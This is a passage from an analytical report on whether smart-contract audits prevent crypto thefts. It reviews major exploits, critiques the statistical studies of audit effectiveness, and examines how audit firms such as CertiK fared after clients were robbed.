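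Other thieves have stolen the keys themselves. Ronin, a bridge, relied on nine computers called validators to confirm withdrawals. In March 2022, thieves obtained the keys of five of them and took $624 million. Poloniex, another exchange, lost $126 million in November 2023 after someone stole the key to a wallet it kept online. Insiders can also steal without a flaw in the code, and they have done so at projects that CertiK audited.

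An ordinary code audit would not have prevented any of these thefts, but a review might have if it had examined who held the keys, what signers saw before they approved a transaction and how quickly the company could stop a withdrawal.

### How often each kind of failure happens

Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, compares 23,818 audit findings with the 218 thefts. The findings come from reports that 22 security firms published. He sorted them into about twenty categories, first by matching words in their titles and then by using a language model for many of the rest. He took the thefts, worth $7.76 billion in total, from Rekt's archive, leaving out rug pulls and entries without a usable loss figure.

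The problems auditors find differ greatly from the causes of theft. Logic errors, poor code quality and inadequate input checks make up 37.6% of the auditors' findings. Of the three, only logic errors appear among Beyer's causes of theft, and they account for 3.8% of the money lost. Stolen keys and phishing account for 43.9% of the losses but hardly appear in audit reports. Beyer groups them with two smaller causes, attacks through a supplier's software or services and the capture of a project's votes, and the four together account for 49.6%.

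Auditors may still be spending their time on the right flaws. When they find a logic error and the team fixes it before launch, the error counts as a finding and no thief can use it. A category with many findings and few losses may therefore be the one where audits work best. Beyer says that the two collections describe different things and that his results do not show audits to be ineffective. The more reliable conclusion is that code review does not address a large part of the risk.

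The share of losses from stolen keys, phishing and similar causes depends on a few enormous thefts. It is 49.6% with Bybit and about 38% without it. Beyer also seems to have left Ronin out of this group, since his 2022 total for the group is $502 million and Ronin alone lost $624 million. He says elsewhere that Ronin lost its money to stolen keys, and counting it as well as Bybit would raise the share to about 58%. By number of thefts, the group's share is only 32% (69 of 218). Centralised exchanges like Bybit also make up 29% of the losses, and they rely far less on smart contracts than a DeFi lending protocol does. A depositor in such a protocol probably has more reason to worry about the code than the 49.6% figure implies.

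Audited victims lost $4.3 billion, about 55% of the total. Without Bybit, the share is about 45%. Neither figure shows whether audits reduce theft, because the data leave out protocols that were not robbed.

Beyer then looks at the twelve largest thefts from audited projects and says that nine had causes outside the normal scope of an audit. His own table supports eight:

| Cause | Projects | Stolen |
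|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys or deceived staff | Bybit, Poloniex, Harmony, HTX, Orbit | $1,837 million |
| Forged proof accepted by a bridge | BNB Bridge | $586 million |
| Flaw in smart-contract code | Euler, Nomad, Fei/Rari, Qubit | $547 million |
| Passwords for an outside database | Mixin | $200 million |
| Votes bought with a flash loan | Beanstalk | $181 million |

The text attributes only the Nomad, Euler and Qubit thefts to code flaws and omits Fei/Rari, a lending protocol that lost $80 million to a reentrancy attack. In such an attack, the thief's program calls a contract again before the contract has finished updating its records, which lets the thief withdraw the same money more than once. Auditors have looked for this error for years.

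Two of the remaining eight are also debatable. The attacker at Beanstalk borrowed enough voting power to pass a proposal that handed over the project's funds. The voting rules accepted borrowed votes, and an auditor who checks whether users can profit while following the rules might have objected to that. The BNB Bridge thief got past the software that verifies proofs. That software was not a smart contract, but someone could have reviewed it. On the broadest view of what an audit could cover, six of the twelve were out of reach rather than nine.

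The table also leaves out Balancer, whose loss of more than $100 million would have put it among the twelve and added another case caused by a code flaw. Rekt's records of who had an audit may be incomplete.

Beyer is also too generous to auditors about the code flaws he does list. He writes that in cases such as Nomad and Euler, the code that failed differed identifiably from the code the auditors had reviewed. That is right for Nomad, at least according to Quantstamp. For Euler, it conflicts with statements from both Euler and Sherlock that Sherlock reviewed the faulty function. Another of his explanations, that a flaw lay on a path the review had not fully covered, is hard to distinguish from the auditors missing the flaw.

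### "Out of scope"

After a theft, auditors often reply that the part that failed was outside their scope. This argument is strongest when the contracts worked as designed, as OpenZeppelin says every contract did in the KelpDAO theft. KelpDAO's bridge released tokens worth about $292 million to an attacker after an outside verification service approved a message. OpenZeppelin says no audit would have caught the problem, because auditors examine the logic of the code. KelpDAO blocked further withdrawals within the hour, but the attacker had already used most of the tokens as collateral on another protocol and borrowed $190 million.

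Holding an audit firm responsible for files that nobody paid it to read would be unreasonable. If firms were responsible for everything a client does, they would charge far more or turn away the complicated projects that need them most. Firms also state the scope in the report, so a client who wants the bridge settings or the keys checked can ask for that separately.

Depositors, however, did not choose the scope, and the badge does not show it. Someone looking at Euler in early 2023 could have counted six audit firms without learning that most of them had never read donateToReserves. CertiK, whose badges can already appear inside wallets and price-tracking sites, could show the scope there too. A firm that lets clients use its name without the scope should expect complaints when the unreviewed part fails. Dave Schwed, then chief operating officer of Halborn, proposed to Blockworks that every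 report include a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited code, which software would automatically compare with the live version. Such software would have raised an alarm about Nomad but would not have helped Raft or Bybit.

Even an audit's scope can be disputed. Cork, another DeFi protocol, lost $12 million on 28 May 2025, and wrote in its post-mortem that none of its audits had flagged the vulnerability. Some of the auditors replied that the code was outside the scope of their reviews. Rekt's *After the Post-Mortem* reports that Jack Sanford, the head of Sherlock, one of Cork's auditors, then published an analysis. In it he said that three of the firms had documented exactly which version they read, but that Cantina and Spearbit, which were merging at the time, had relied on private files and left out the identifiers that would show which code they had covered.

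Sanford's firm competes with the ones he criticised. A message on the blockchain from the attacker's account claimed that Sherlock had missed the flaw. The head of the merged firm called Sanford's article a gross misrepresentation but said that confidentiality agreements kept him from explaining why. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check his defence until the documents are public, and a firm that had missed a flaw could give the same answer.

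In a theft on 13 October 2026, someone created 19 million unauthorised THEO tokens, the currency of a new blockchain called Autheo, on another blockchain named Base. Chowdhary (2026), in *Audited three times, exploited anyway*, reports that Halborn, CertiK and Avelar Labs had all reviewed the project and that the token's price fell 92% within a day. Suspicion fell on the bridge that carries THEO between blockchains, but Autheo had not confirmed the cause.

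Chowdhary gives the proceeds as about $1.76 million and warns that the figure comes from a single news outlet. It looks too high, because the token traded at about $0.08 before the theft, making 19 million tokens worth roughly $1.5 million, and the price was falling as the thief sold. Chowdhary treats the case as a problem of scope, since auditors examine bridges less often than ordinary token contracts. That is plausible, but the cause could equally be a wrong setting, a flaw in the shared bridge software that Autheo built on, or a mistake in code that one of the three firms had read.

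## Do audits make theft less likely?

The thefts described so far show that an audit can fail, but not how often audits fail or how many thefts they prevent. People who argue about audits tend to cite the share of robbed projects that had an audit. Halborn put it at about 20% for the 100 largest DeFi thefts, while Beyer counted 105 of 218, or 48%. Neither figure shows that thieves mostly succeed against unaudited code, as a seller of audits might claim from the first, or that an audit is no better than chance, as a sceptic might claim from the second.

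### Why the share of audited victims misleads

The figures differ partly because people count different thefts and define "audited" differently. Beyer's list includes centralised exchanges, and he counts a project as audited even if no audit covered the code that failed, as with Nomad.

Two academic papers that share several authors show how much such choices matter. Both start from 181 incidents between April 2018 and April 2022. Feng and colleagues counted a project as audited only if the audit came before the attack. They found 43 exploited flaws in audited projects and 140 in unaudited ones, an audited share of about 23%. (They give a total of 189, which leaves six unexplained.) Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, matched the thefts to a public list of protocols and got 56 victims, of which 23 (41%) were audited. That list probably omitted many small, short-lived projects, few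 of which would have paid for an audit.

Even if everyone agreed on the count, it would not measure whether audits work, because it also depends on how many protocols buy them. If every protocol had an audit, and audits prevented nine thefts in ten, all the remaining victims would still be audited. Let q be the share of all protocols that have an audit, and let R be the theft rate among audited protocols divided by the rate among unaudited ones. Then

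share of victims with an audit = q·R / (q·R + 1 − q)

Suppose audits halve the risk of theft, so R = 0.5. If 20% of protocols have an audit, 11% of the victims will have one. If 90% have an audit, 82% of the victims will, even though the audits work equally well in both cases.

The same formula can be solved for R using Beyer's 48%. If 46% of protocols have an audit, as in the sample of Landsman and colleagues, R is about 1.1, so thieves robbed audited protocols slightly more often than others. If 73% have one, as in the sample of Zhou and colleagues, R is about 0.35, so thieves robbed audited protocols about a third as often. Neither percentage quite fits Beyer's list, which includes exchanges. Without some estimate of q, his 48% is compatible both with audits that do nothing and with audits that prevent most thefts.

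### Theft rates with and without an audit

Comparing theft rates requires counting the protocols that were not robbed as well. Zhou and colleagues took the 1,080 protocols then listed on the tracker DeFiLlama and kept the 776 that ran on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain, two large blockchains. They checked which of these had been attacked by 30 April 2022.

| | Attacked | Not attacked | Total | Share attacked |
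|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 23 | 540 | 563 | 4.09% |
| Not audited | 33 | 180 | 213 | 15.49% |
| All | 56 | 720 | 776 | 7.22% |

Attackers hit audited protocols about a quarter as often as unaudited ones. Of the 776 protocols on the list, 73% had an audit, so if audits had made no difference, about 41 of the 56 victims would have had one. Only 23 of the victims (41%) did.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can cut the chance of an exploit by a factor of four, but warn that this is a rough approximation because there were only 56 victims. The main problem is that the table does not show that the audits caused the difference. Sampling error matters less, because a standard 95% confidence interval puts the exploit rate for audited protocols between about 16% and 44% of the rate for other protocols, which is a large difference even at the top of the range.

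Zhou and colleagues took each protocol's audit status from databases as they stood on 20 June 2022, seven weeks after the last theft they counted. A protocol that lost its users' money in 2021 and then hired an auditor would count as an audited victim, which makes audits look worse than they are. But a protocol that thieves emptied in its first month, and whose team then gave up, never had time to buy an audit, while the survivors had months or years. Since most thefts happen early in a protocol's life, this could make audits look much better than they are.

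The other difficulty is a selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before any audit. Teams that pay for an audit may be better funded, more careful or more honest than teams that do not, so their protocols might have suffered fewer thefts anyway. Selection can also work the other way, since protocols with riskier designs are more likely to hire an auditor.

In a separate analysis, Zhou and colleagues looked only at the victims and asked whether precautions reduced the harm, measured by the money lost and the fall in the token's price. They combined two precautions, an audit and an emergency switch that can stop the protocol, and found no strong evidence that these helped (p = 0.21, so a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in five if the precautions did nothing). This is consistent with the fourfold gap, because an audit might prevent many thefts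 without reducing the harm from those that happen.

### Comparing similar protocols

Landsman and colleagues made the most serious attempt to address both difficulties. They linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to the protocols in their sample and recorded more than 300 thefts up to June 2025. They counted a protocol as audited only if a firm had reviewed it before launch, which removes the confusion over timing. About 4% of the 4,108 protocols suffered a theft within six months of launch. Nearly 80% of the thefts in the data happened in that period, many of them in the first three months, so the study covers the time when a review before launch should matter most.

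The first analysis was a regression, a statistical model that estimated the link between audits and theft while holding other measured features constant. These included the protocol's deposits on its first day, its funding, its use of oracles, the number of blockchains it ran on, the type of service and the month of launch. Audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of a theft than unaudited ones, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Clients of top-tier auditors had about 45% higher odds, which is statistically significant.

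Landsman and colleagues do not think audits cause thefts. They compare the finding to the fact that police stations are more common in neighbourhoods with more crime. Lending protocols, for example, had about four times the odds of a theft as protocols in the study's catch-all category, and were somewhat more likely to hire a top-tier auditor. But the regression already adjusts for lending, so lending cannot explain the remaining gap. That gap must come from something the researchers did not measure, such as how novel the code was, or from chance.

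They then matched each audited protocol with an unaudited one that had been about equally likely to hire an auditor, as estimated from the measured features. If two protocols have similar measured features and only one has an audit, a difference in thefts is more plausibly due to the audit. Among the matched protocols, audited ones had about 16% higher odds of a theft, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the odds really differed. The 95% range runs from 18% lower odds to 62% higher.

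That range is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the 77% lower odds for audited protocols in the table above. The matched comparison deserves more trust because it fixes the timing and compares similar protocols. It is still biased, since it counts a protocol that bought its first audit a month after launch as unaudited. Matching also accounts only for recorded features. If audited protocols are riskier in ways the data do not capture, which is how Landsman and colleagues explain their first result, the matched protocols differ in those ways too.

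### The FBI notice as an instrument

Economists deal with unrecorded differences by looking for an instrument, something that makes some protocols more likely to get an audit but is otherwise unrelated to whether a thief succeeds. A lottery for free audits would be ideal. Winners and losers would start out equally at risk, so any later difference in thefts would be due to the audits.

In place of a lottery, Landsman and colleagues used the FBI's 2022 advice to check for audits. Because everyone could read the notice, they needed a group that would react more strongly than the rest. They chose protocols run as a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which holders of the project's token vote on its decisions and can press for an audit. About 8% of the protocols were DAOs at launch. The method has two stages:

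1. Measure how much more the audit rate rose among DAOs after the notice than among other protocols. The answer was about 11 percentage points.
2. Use only the part of the variation in audits that the notice explains, and test whether it predicts thefts. It did not.

The coefficient for theft is 0.382, with a standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate) of 1.582. Taken at face value, the 95% range runs from audits preventing practically every theft to audits leading to the robbery of nearly every protocol. The result is too imprecise to be evidence for or against audits. Landsman and colleagues read it as agreeing with the matched comparison, but it agrees only in that the estimate is not distinguishable from zero.

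The instrument is also weak. Economists often want a first-stage F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, of at least 10, and the published figures imply about 6. The notice may have led token holders to demand closer monitoring or a slower launch as well as an audit, in which case the method would attribute their effects to the audit too.

### Whether the largest auditors do better

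Landsman and colleagues find no reliable benefit, on average, from having an audit. They also report in their abstract that audits by top-tier firms are associated with fewer thefts and smaller losses, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Landsman and colleagues first used a Heckman correction, which adjusts for non-random samples. It estimates which protocols get audited, then uses the result to adjust a comparison among the 1,849 that were. After this adjustment, clients of top-tier firms were no safer than clients of other firms. But the method doesn't correct for differences between protocols that choose top-tier firms and those that choose others. It also works best when some factor affects whether a protocol buys an audit but not its risk of theft, and Landsman and colleagues do not name one.

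They then used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an instrument. They reasoned that a team with its own programmers could now check more of its code itself, and so needed an expensive auditor less. They counted a team as having its own programmers if it kept a public GitHub repository before launch, as about 7% of the protocols did. After the release, these teams became 17 percentage points less likely than others to choose a top-tier firm. In the second stage, top-tier audits were associated with far fewer thefts.

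The table compares these estimates. A positive number means more thefts, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is not distinguishable from zero.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any audit, measured features only | 0.304 | 0.157 | More thefts, borderline |
| Any audit, matched protocols | 0.145 | 0.173 | No detectable effect |
| Any audit, FBI notice | 0.382 | 1.582 | Too vague to use |
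| Top-tier, measured features only | 0.371 | 0.181 | More thefts |
| Top-tier, Heckman correction | 0.173 | 0.254 | No detectable effect |
| Top-tier, ChatGPT release | −1.710 | 0.323 | Far fewer thefts |

The last estimate, −1.71, cannot be a change in the probability of theft, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The table in the draft describes the method as IV-probit, in which a coefficient shifts a hidden score that the model then converts into a probability. For a protocol with a 4% risk of theft, a shift of −1.71 would reduce the risk to about 0.03%, so a top-tier audit would prevent more than 99 thefts in 100. That is not credible, because about a third of the thefts in Beyer's list involved stolen keys, phishing and similar causes that no code review can prevent.

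The comparison also depends on very few cases. Only about 290 protocols had a public repository, counting those launched before and after ChatGPT. If their risk was average, about a dozen of them suffered a theft.

The instrument is questionable too. It is valid only if ChatGPT affected thefts solely by changing which auditor a team hired, but Landsman and colleagues chose it because it helps teams check their own code, which should affect thefts directly. They argue that the release did not change the flaws in code differently for teams with and without a repository. However, they also find that developers with public code made fewer changes on days when ChatGPT was down, so the tool was clearly part of how they worked.

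The direction of the error is hard to predict. The estimate is negative only if protocols with public repositories suffered relatively more thefts after ChatGPT's release, which the method attributes to their smaller use of top-tier firms. The same pattern would appear if thieves used ChatGPT to search public code for flaws, or if developers published flawed code that ChatGPT had written. In either case, the method would overstate the value of a top-tier audit. If ChatGPT mainly helped teams find their own mistakes, the method would understate it.

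Landsman and colleagues also tried an instrument based on the blockchain where a protocol launched. Some blockchains already had many DAOs, whose members watch over projects, and protocols on those chains were less likely to hire a top-tier firm. This method also estimates fewer thefts and smaller losses with top-tier auditors. But if DAO members spot problems, they may prevent thefts themselves, which would again violate the assumption that the instrument affects theft only through the choice of auditor.

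The evidence that audits reduce losses is weaker than the evidence that they make theft less likely. With the ChatGPT instrument, the estimated effect on losses is −5.488, with a standard error of 5.145. Landsman and colleagues call this significant, but by their own table it is not. They also describe the measure as the loss once a theft has occurred, yet most of these regressions include protocols that had no theft, so the estimates mix the chance of a theft with its size.

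Finally, "top-tier" refers to market share, not quality. The six firms that Landsman and colleagues name as leaders do not include OpenZeppelin or Trail of Bits, both well known for careful work. Their definition would put such firms in the bottom tier with the cheapest auditors. Even if top-tier audits were reliably linked to better outcomes, that would not show whether large firms read code better, attract better clients or turn away the worst ones.

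### How much the null result can tell us

The finding that audits in general have no detectable effect is more solid than the finding about top-tier firms, but the study could have missed a real effect. Only about 200 of the 4,108 protocols were robbed, and the precision of every comparison depends on that number rather than the total. Given the standard error in the matched comparison, audits would have to lower the odds of theft by nearly 40% for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

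Audits could easily be useful and still have an effect too small for the study to detect reliably. Suppose a third of thefts bypass the code, and audits prevent half of the rest. Audits would then prevent one theft in three. That would be well worth $50,000 to most protocols that hold millions, but the study could still find no effect.

The "any audit" average also combines brief scans by low-cost firms with several weeks' work by careful teams. If half of all audits were worthless and the other half prevented 40% of thefts, the average reduction would be 20%, too small to detect in this data. That would be consistent with quality mattering, although market share may be a poor measure of quality.

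Two features of the market could also hide a real benefit from audits. Protocols often copy each other's public code, so an unaudited protocol may be running contracts that an auditor checked for someone else. That would narrow the difference in safety between audited and unaudited protocols. Audits may also attract thieves by attracting money. Knechel, Maex and Park found that deposits grow after an audit, and a thief has more reason to study a protocol that holds $50 million than one that holds $1 million. This added risk could roughly cancel out any benefit from safer code. Landsman and colleagues adjust for deposits on the first day, but not for money that arrives later.

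That last possibility matters as much to a depositor as the technical question does. Someone choosing between two protocols wants to know which is less likely to lose their money, for whatever reason, and the matched comparison gives no reason to prefer a protocol because it had some audit before launch. A developer deciding whether to pay for an audit wants to know whether their own code will be safer with a review than without one, and the null result is much weaker evidence about that.

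A lottery for free audits would give stronger evidence. Researchers would need about 2,200 protocols, half of them given a free audit, to have an 80% chance of detecting that audits halve a 4% risk of theft. The Uniswap security fund had helped a little over 25 projects by early 2026. A smaller trial could count the serious flaws left in the code at launch, which are more common than thefts, but a second team of reviewers would have to find them.

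### What the auditors of robbed projects had reported

Feng and colleagues read the audit reports of projects that attackers later hit, compared each exploited flaw with what the auditors had written, and sorted the 43 cases into three groups.

| What the report shows about the exploited flaw | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors reported it | 7 | 16% |
| They checked for that kind of flaw but did not find it | 11 | 26% |
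| The report does not mention it | 25 | 58% |

All of these cases ended in an attack, so the table leaves out every audit that led a team to fix a dangerous flaw in time.

In the seven cases where the auditors had reported the flaw, three teams did nothing about it, although acting on the finding could have saved their users' money. One team fixed part of the flaw, and two tried to fix it but apparently failed. Feng and colleagues could not tell what happened in the seventh case.

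The eleven flaws that auditors looked for and missed were mostly familiar. Five were checks missing from the code, as in Euler's donation function, and three were calls to untrusted contracts. The other three were a reentrancy flaw, a manipulated oracle and a fake token.

The largest group is the hardest to interpret. A report might omit a flaw because the faulty code was out of scope, because the auditors never thought of that kind of attack, or because they checked for it but did not record the check. Zhou and colleagues read 30 reports from six firms. Every firm had at least one report that mentioned checking for faulty access control, which lets the wrong people use a function, but only 19 of the 30 reports mention the check. If auditors often leave such checks out of their reports, they looked for and missed more than eleven flaws.

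CertiK audited 13 of the 36 projects in the second and third groups, far more than any other firm. But it also had one of the largest client lists in the market, so the 13 cases cannot show whether its audits were worse than average without knowing how many of its clients were never attacked. The share of victims with an audit has the same limitation.

Feng and colleagues also compared the flaws that attackers exploited. In unaudited projects, a significantly larger share lay outside the contracts and the protocol's design, in a category that includes stolen keys, phishing, hidden back doors and insider theft. They take this as evidence that audits help prevent such attacks. That is plausible for back doors, because an auditor who reads the contract can notice a function that lets the owner withdraw everyone's deposits. But a code audit does little to protect a password, and a team that plans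 to steal from its users has good reason to avoid a careful auditor.

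## Did audit firms lose business after failures?

Depositors cannot easily judge an audit in advance, but an audit firm would still have a reason to work carefully if each robbery of a client drove other clients away. Landsman and colleagues tested whether robberies reduced the market share of the six firms they name as top-tier auditors. Three months after a client was robbed, the firm's share was about 4 percentage points lower than expected. At six and twelve months, they could no longer detect a loss. Robbed protocols did tend to leave smaller audit firms, often for larger ones. CertiK, the biggest firm, has kept finding clients and investors through a series of public embarrassments. Its accounts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much business it lost because of them.

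### The market-share test

Market share here is roughly the fraction of newly launched protocols that a firm had audited. Landsman and colleagues followed it month by month for each of the six firms, using this model:

share of firm i in month t + h = β·H(i, t) + a(i) + d(t) + error

H is 1 in the months after thieves rob one of the firm's clients, and 0 otherwise. The term a(i) accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as SlowMist's smaller size, which could otherwise look like a loss of business after a theft. The term d(t) accounts for anything that affects all six firms in the same month, such as a slump in new protocols. β is the remaining change in market share associated with a client's robbery. The researchers estimated it at horizons h of 3, 6 and 12 months.

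Results are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The 95% ranges are for the first column of estimates and allow for there being only six firms.

| Months after the theft | Every protocol counts equally | 95% range | Protocols weighted by deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.2 (1.5) | −8.1 to −0.3 | −4.2 (1.6) |
| 6 | +1.6 (1.3) | −1.7 to +4.9 | +2.2 (1.5) |
| 12 | −1.6 (1.8) | −6.2 to +3.0 | −2.2 (1.9) |

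The loss at three months is probably real, but it could be anything from almost nothing to eight points. The six-month estimate is some evidence of recovery, since its range excludes a continuing loss of 4.2 points. At twelve months the estimate is negative again, and a loss as large as the first is well within its range. A lasting loss is therefore possible even where the estimate is not statistically significant, and the change of sign at each step looks more like noise than a steady recovery. Landsman and colleagues call the penalty short-lived, which is a reasonable guess.

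The standard errors are also doubtful because there are only six firms. The method that produces them treats each firm as an independent unit and works well with several dozen, but with six it tends to make estimates look more precise than they are. The firms are not really independent either, because one firm's lost client may become another's new one. If every lost client went to one of the other five firms, the 4.2-point gap would consist of a 3.5-point loss for the robbed client's auditor and an average gain of 0.7 points for each rival.

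Landsman and colleagues compare the 4.2-point loss with an average share of 20% and conclude that the affected firm lost about a fifth of its share. The 20% is hard to reconcile with the rest of their draft, which puts the largest firms' combined share at between 17% and 53%, or about 3% to 9% each. Six firms with 20% each would also add up to 120% of the market, which is possible only if some protocols hired more than one firm. Perhaps the researchers measured shares against a smaller total, such as the six firms' own audits, in which case the average would be one-sixth, or 17%. The loss could be a fifth of a large firm's share, or much more if its usual share is below 10%.

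The amount stolen seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced H with the logarithm of the loss, the coefficient at three months was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.001. They describe this as a fall of 0.2 points in market share each time the loss doubles, but the fall is about 0.14 points, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. Even a theft a hundred times larger would reduce the auditor's share by less than one extra point, though this figure is rough because the coefficient is rounded to a single digit.

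The timing of the penalty is plausible because teams choose their auditors weeks or months before launch. A theft in March can hardly change who audited the protocols that launch in April. A loss that appears at three months and is gone by six would mean that one or two waves of potential clients avoided the firm before demand recovered.

The test could understate the penalty for two reasons. First, H treats every theft from a client alike, whether the auditor missed a flaw in code it had read or a thief stole a password that no auditor was asked to protect. Potential clients may react strongly to the first kind and ignore the second, and the estimate would average the two. Second, most thefts happen soon after launch, so a firm is more likely to have a client robbed just after a busy period. If busy periods last, the firm's share will still be above its own average a few months later, which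 would hide part of any loss.

Market share also differs from revenue. A firm that audits 35 of 100 new protocols in one period and 60 of 200 in the next has lost five points of market share but gained 25 clients. The numbers of launches and auditors both changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025. Weighting protocols by their deposits partly accounts for their size, but not for audit fees. Market share also leaves out repeat audits of existing protocols and the monitoring and tracing services that several of these firms sell, and a theft can increase demand for those services.

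### What robbed clients did next

The market-share test covers clients in general. Landsman and colleagues also examined how robbed protocols responded, using the 1,179 larger protocols in their sample because smaller ones disclose too little about their response. The odds of changing auditor, or hiring one for the first time, were about 1.8 times as high for robbed protocols as for the others. The direction of the change depended on the kind of firm they had used before. The table converts the published coefficients into odds.

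| Change | Odds relative to protocols not robbed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier firm to another top-tier firm | 1.1 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Top-tier firm to smaller firm | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Smaller firm to top-tier firm | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.7 |
| Smaller firm to another smaller firm | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| No auditor to top-tier firm | 4.9 | 1.5 to 16 |
| No auditor to smaller firm | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

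Smaller firms therefore lose robbed clients, and the top-tier firms pick up many of them. Landsman and colleagues say that a smaller firm's robbed client is 2.6 times as likely to move to a top-tier firm as to another smaller one, but they reached that figure by dividing one coefficient by the other. The ratio of the odds is about 2.2, and the estimates for the two kinds of move are too imprecise to be sure that they differ.

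Robbed clients of top-tier firms were not detectably more likely to leave than other clients, but the ranges are wide enough that they could have been nearly three times as likely. The first row is also ambiguous, because the researchers describe it in one place as staying with a top-tier firm and in another read it as evidence about switching. If it means staying, only the second row shows whether clients left, and it gives little evidence either way.

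A client of CertiK or Halborn that wants to reassure its users after a theft cannot switch to a more prominent auditor. Many robbed protocols also close, so their auditors lose future work without the client choosing to leave.

Robbed protocols were also more likely to start bug bounties, with about 2.8 times the odds of other protocols. The increase was larger among former clients of smaller audit firms (2.5 times) than among those of top-tier firms (1.6 times, only marginally significant). A team that adds a bounty has presumably decided that its audit was not enough, but the audit firm does not necessarily lose business.

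New protocols reacted similarly to thefts from other projects. After six large thefts, protocols with oracles moved towards top-tier firms and became about 5 percentage points less likely than others to choose a smaller one. Lending protocols also turned away from smaller firms, by about 5 points, but without a detectable move to the top tier. One of the six thefts was from Euler, which Halborn, a top-tier firm, had audited. A large theft may frighten new teams into hiring a better-known firm, and so bring business to large audit firms as a group even when one of them had worked for the victim.

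### Poly Network and the value of publicity

Landsman and colleagues add a case study to the statistics. Poly Network ran a bridge, and in August 2021 a hacker took more than $600 million from it, most of which the hacker later returned. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken each responded differently:

- CertiK published a technical explanation of the flaw within 48 hours. Others in the industry praised it, and so did the hacker.
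- PeckShield posted live updates on Twitter and followed the stolen money as it moved. Its analysis was less complete than CertiK's, but many people saw it.
- Hacken reassured its clients in private, reviewed its own work internally and did not quickly publish a prominent report.

CertiK's share of new protocols fell from about 35% to 25% after the theft, then recovered, and the firm strengthened its lead. PeckShield recovered a little and settled at 5–10%. Hacken's share dropped from 15–20% to below 5% and stayed there. Landsman and colleagues conclude that a fast and visible response protects an auditor's reputation.

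This can be read as a story about accountability only if the three firms had audited Poly Network. According to a note under the researchers' chart, they had done so before the launch. In discussing the case, the researchers don't cite an audit report from any of the firms or describe what they had examined, so the claim rests on that note. The other available record covers work done after the theft. The Daily Hodl (2021), a crypto news site, reproduces Poly Network's announcement that it had repaired the flaw, which had let the hacker replace the bridge's "keeper" address with one of their own. The repair limited which contracts and functions the bridge could call, and Poly Network said that PeckShield had reviewed it.

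Poly Network hired PeckShield less than a week after the $600 million theft. PeckShield was not punished much, whether it had also audited the original code and was rehired despite missing the flaw, or had not and gained work because of the theft.

The same uncertainty applies to the three market shares, because it is unclear whether the firms had audited the bridge. If all three had audited it and missed the flaw, CertiK's share rose and Hacken's collapsed after the same failure, and the researchers attribute the difference to how each firm behaved afterwards. If none had, the firms gained or lost share according to how much they published about a failure that wasn't theirs. In both cases, a firm does better by quickly publishing an analysis than by having been right beforehand.

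Even that conclusion depends on three firms and one event. Low-cost auditors such as TechRate did a large share of all audits in this period, and other firms were growing into the top tier, so Hacken may have lost clients for reasons unrelated to Poly Network. Prices, the blockchains each firm specialised in and the end of a boom could also have changed market shares. Landsman and colleagues write that Hacken's muted presence "may have contributed" to its decline, and the chart supports no stronger claim.

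Hacken is nevertheless the closest example in this evidence of a large audit firm that shrank after a client's failure. It lost well over half of its market share but survived and stayed on the researchers' list of leading firms.

### Merlin: insider theft after a CertiK audit

The clearest test of CertiK's reputation came on 26 April 2023, when users of Merlin, a new exchange on the zkSync blockchain, lost about $1.82 million. CertiK had finished auditing Merlin's code a few days earlier, and the exchange was raising money by selling a token called MAGE. Merlin's remaining team blamed rogue developers. CertiK at first blamed a single rogue developer, but later concluded that the theft was an inside job, in which people who held the private keys to the project's owner account used that account's powers to take the money.

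CertiK first defended itself by telling the news site DailyCoin that "private key privileges are outside the scope of a smart contract audit" and that such audits cannot prevent rug pulls. It suggested that users look for projects with its KYC badge. It also pointed out that its report on Merlin had warned about centralisation, the danger that a few people hold too much power over a contract.

The first half of this defence is sound, since an auditor reading code cannot know who will later hold a key or whether they are honest. But the code defines what a key lets its holder do. Andy Zhou, head of the rival security firm BlockSec, told DL News that Merlin's contract contained "obvious malicious logic" that the audit had not pointed out. He said the code let the developers withdraw tokens through a feature he had never seen before. Zhou had a commercial reason to criticise CertiK, but his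 claim is specific, and anyone with the code could check it.

CertiK's second point, that it had given a warning, makes its position harder to defend, because if the report covered the owner's powers, those powers were within the scope of the audit. DailyCoin found that the report warned in general terms that concentrated control made the project more vulnerable to a hack, and suggested a remedy, but did not mention the developers taking the money themselves. Rekt News' *From White Hat to Gray Area* goes further and claims that the theft involved the same issue CertiK had marked as resolved, though the article is anonymous, openly hostile to CertiK, and does not reproduce the finding. If the claim is right, CertiK noticed the danger but accepted an inadequate fix, and a depositor who opened the report would have seen the right warning marked as resolved.

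Users were angry, and CertiK changed its tone within a day. The Block's *Crypto security firm vows refunds for victims of Merlin DEX scam* (2023) reports that CertiK was "exploring a community compensation plan". CertiK then told DailyCoin that it would set up a fund with the remaining members of Merlin's team to cover users' losses. It also offered to let the thieves keep 20% of the money, about $364,000, if they returned the other 80%, treating them like honest hackers who had reported a flaw. CertiK did not say whether users' compensation depended on the thieves accepting.

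CertiK later wrote that the plan for the fund had run into difficulties. Two of Merlin's team members had gone through an identity check, but two other core members repeatedly refused to verify their identities, and CertiK says its further requests for information went unanswered. It then began working with the police. It is unclear whether any victim ever received money from CertiK.

CertiK denied any responsibility, but public pressure still led it to promise compensation. So the pressure did discipline the firm somewhat, and a small, obscure auditor might not have responded at all. But full compensation would have cost $1.82 million, or about 0.6% of the $296 million that CertiK had raised from investors by early 2026. A firm that valued its reputation highly would have had a strong reason to pay such a small sum even without the thieves' cooperation.

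### Kraken, Huione and other disputes

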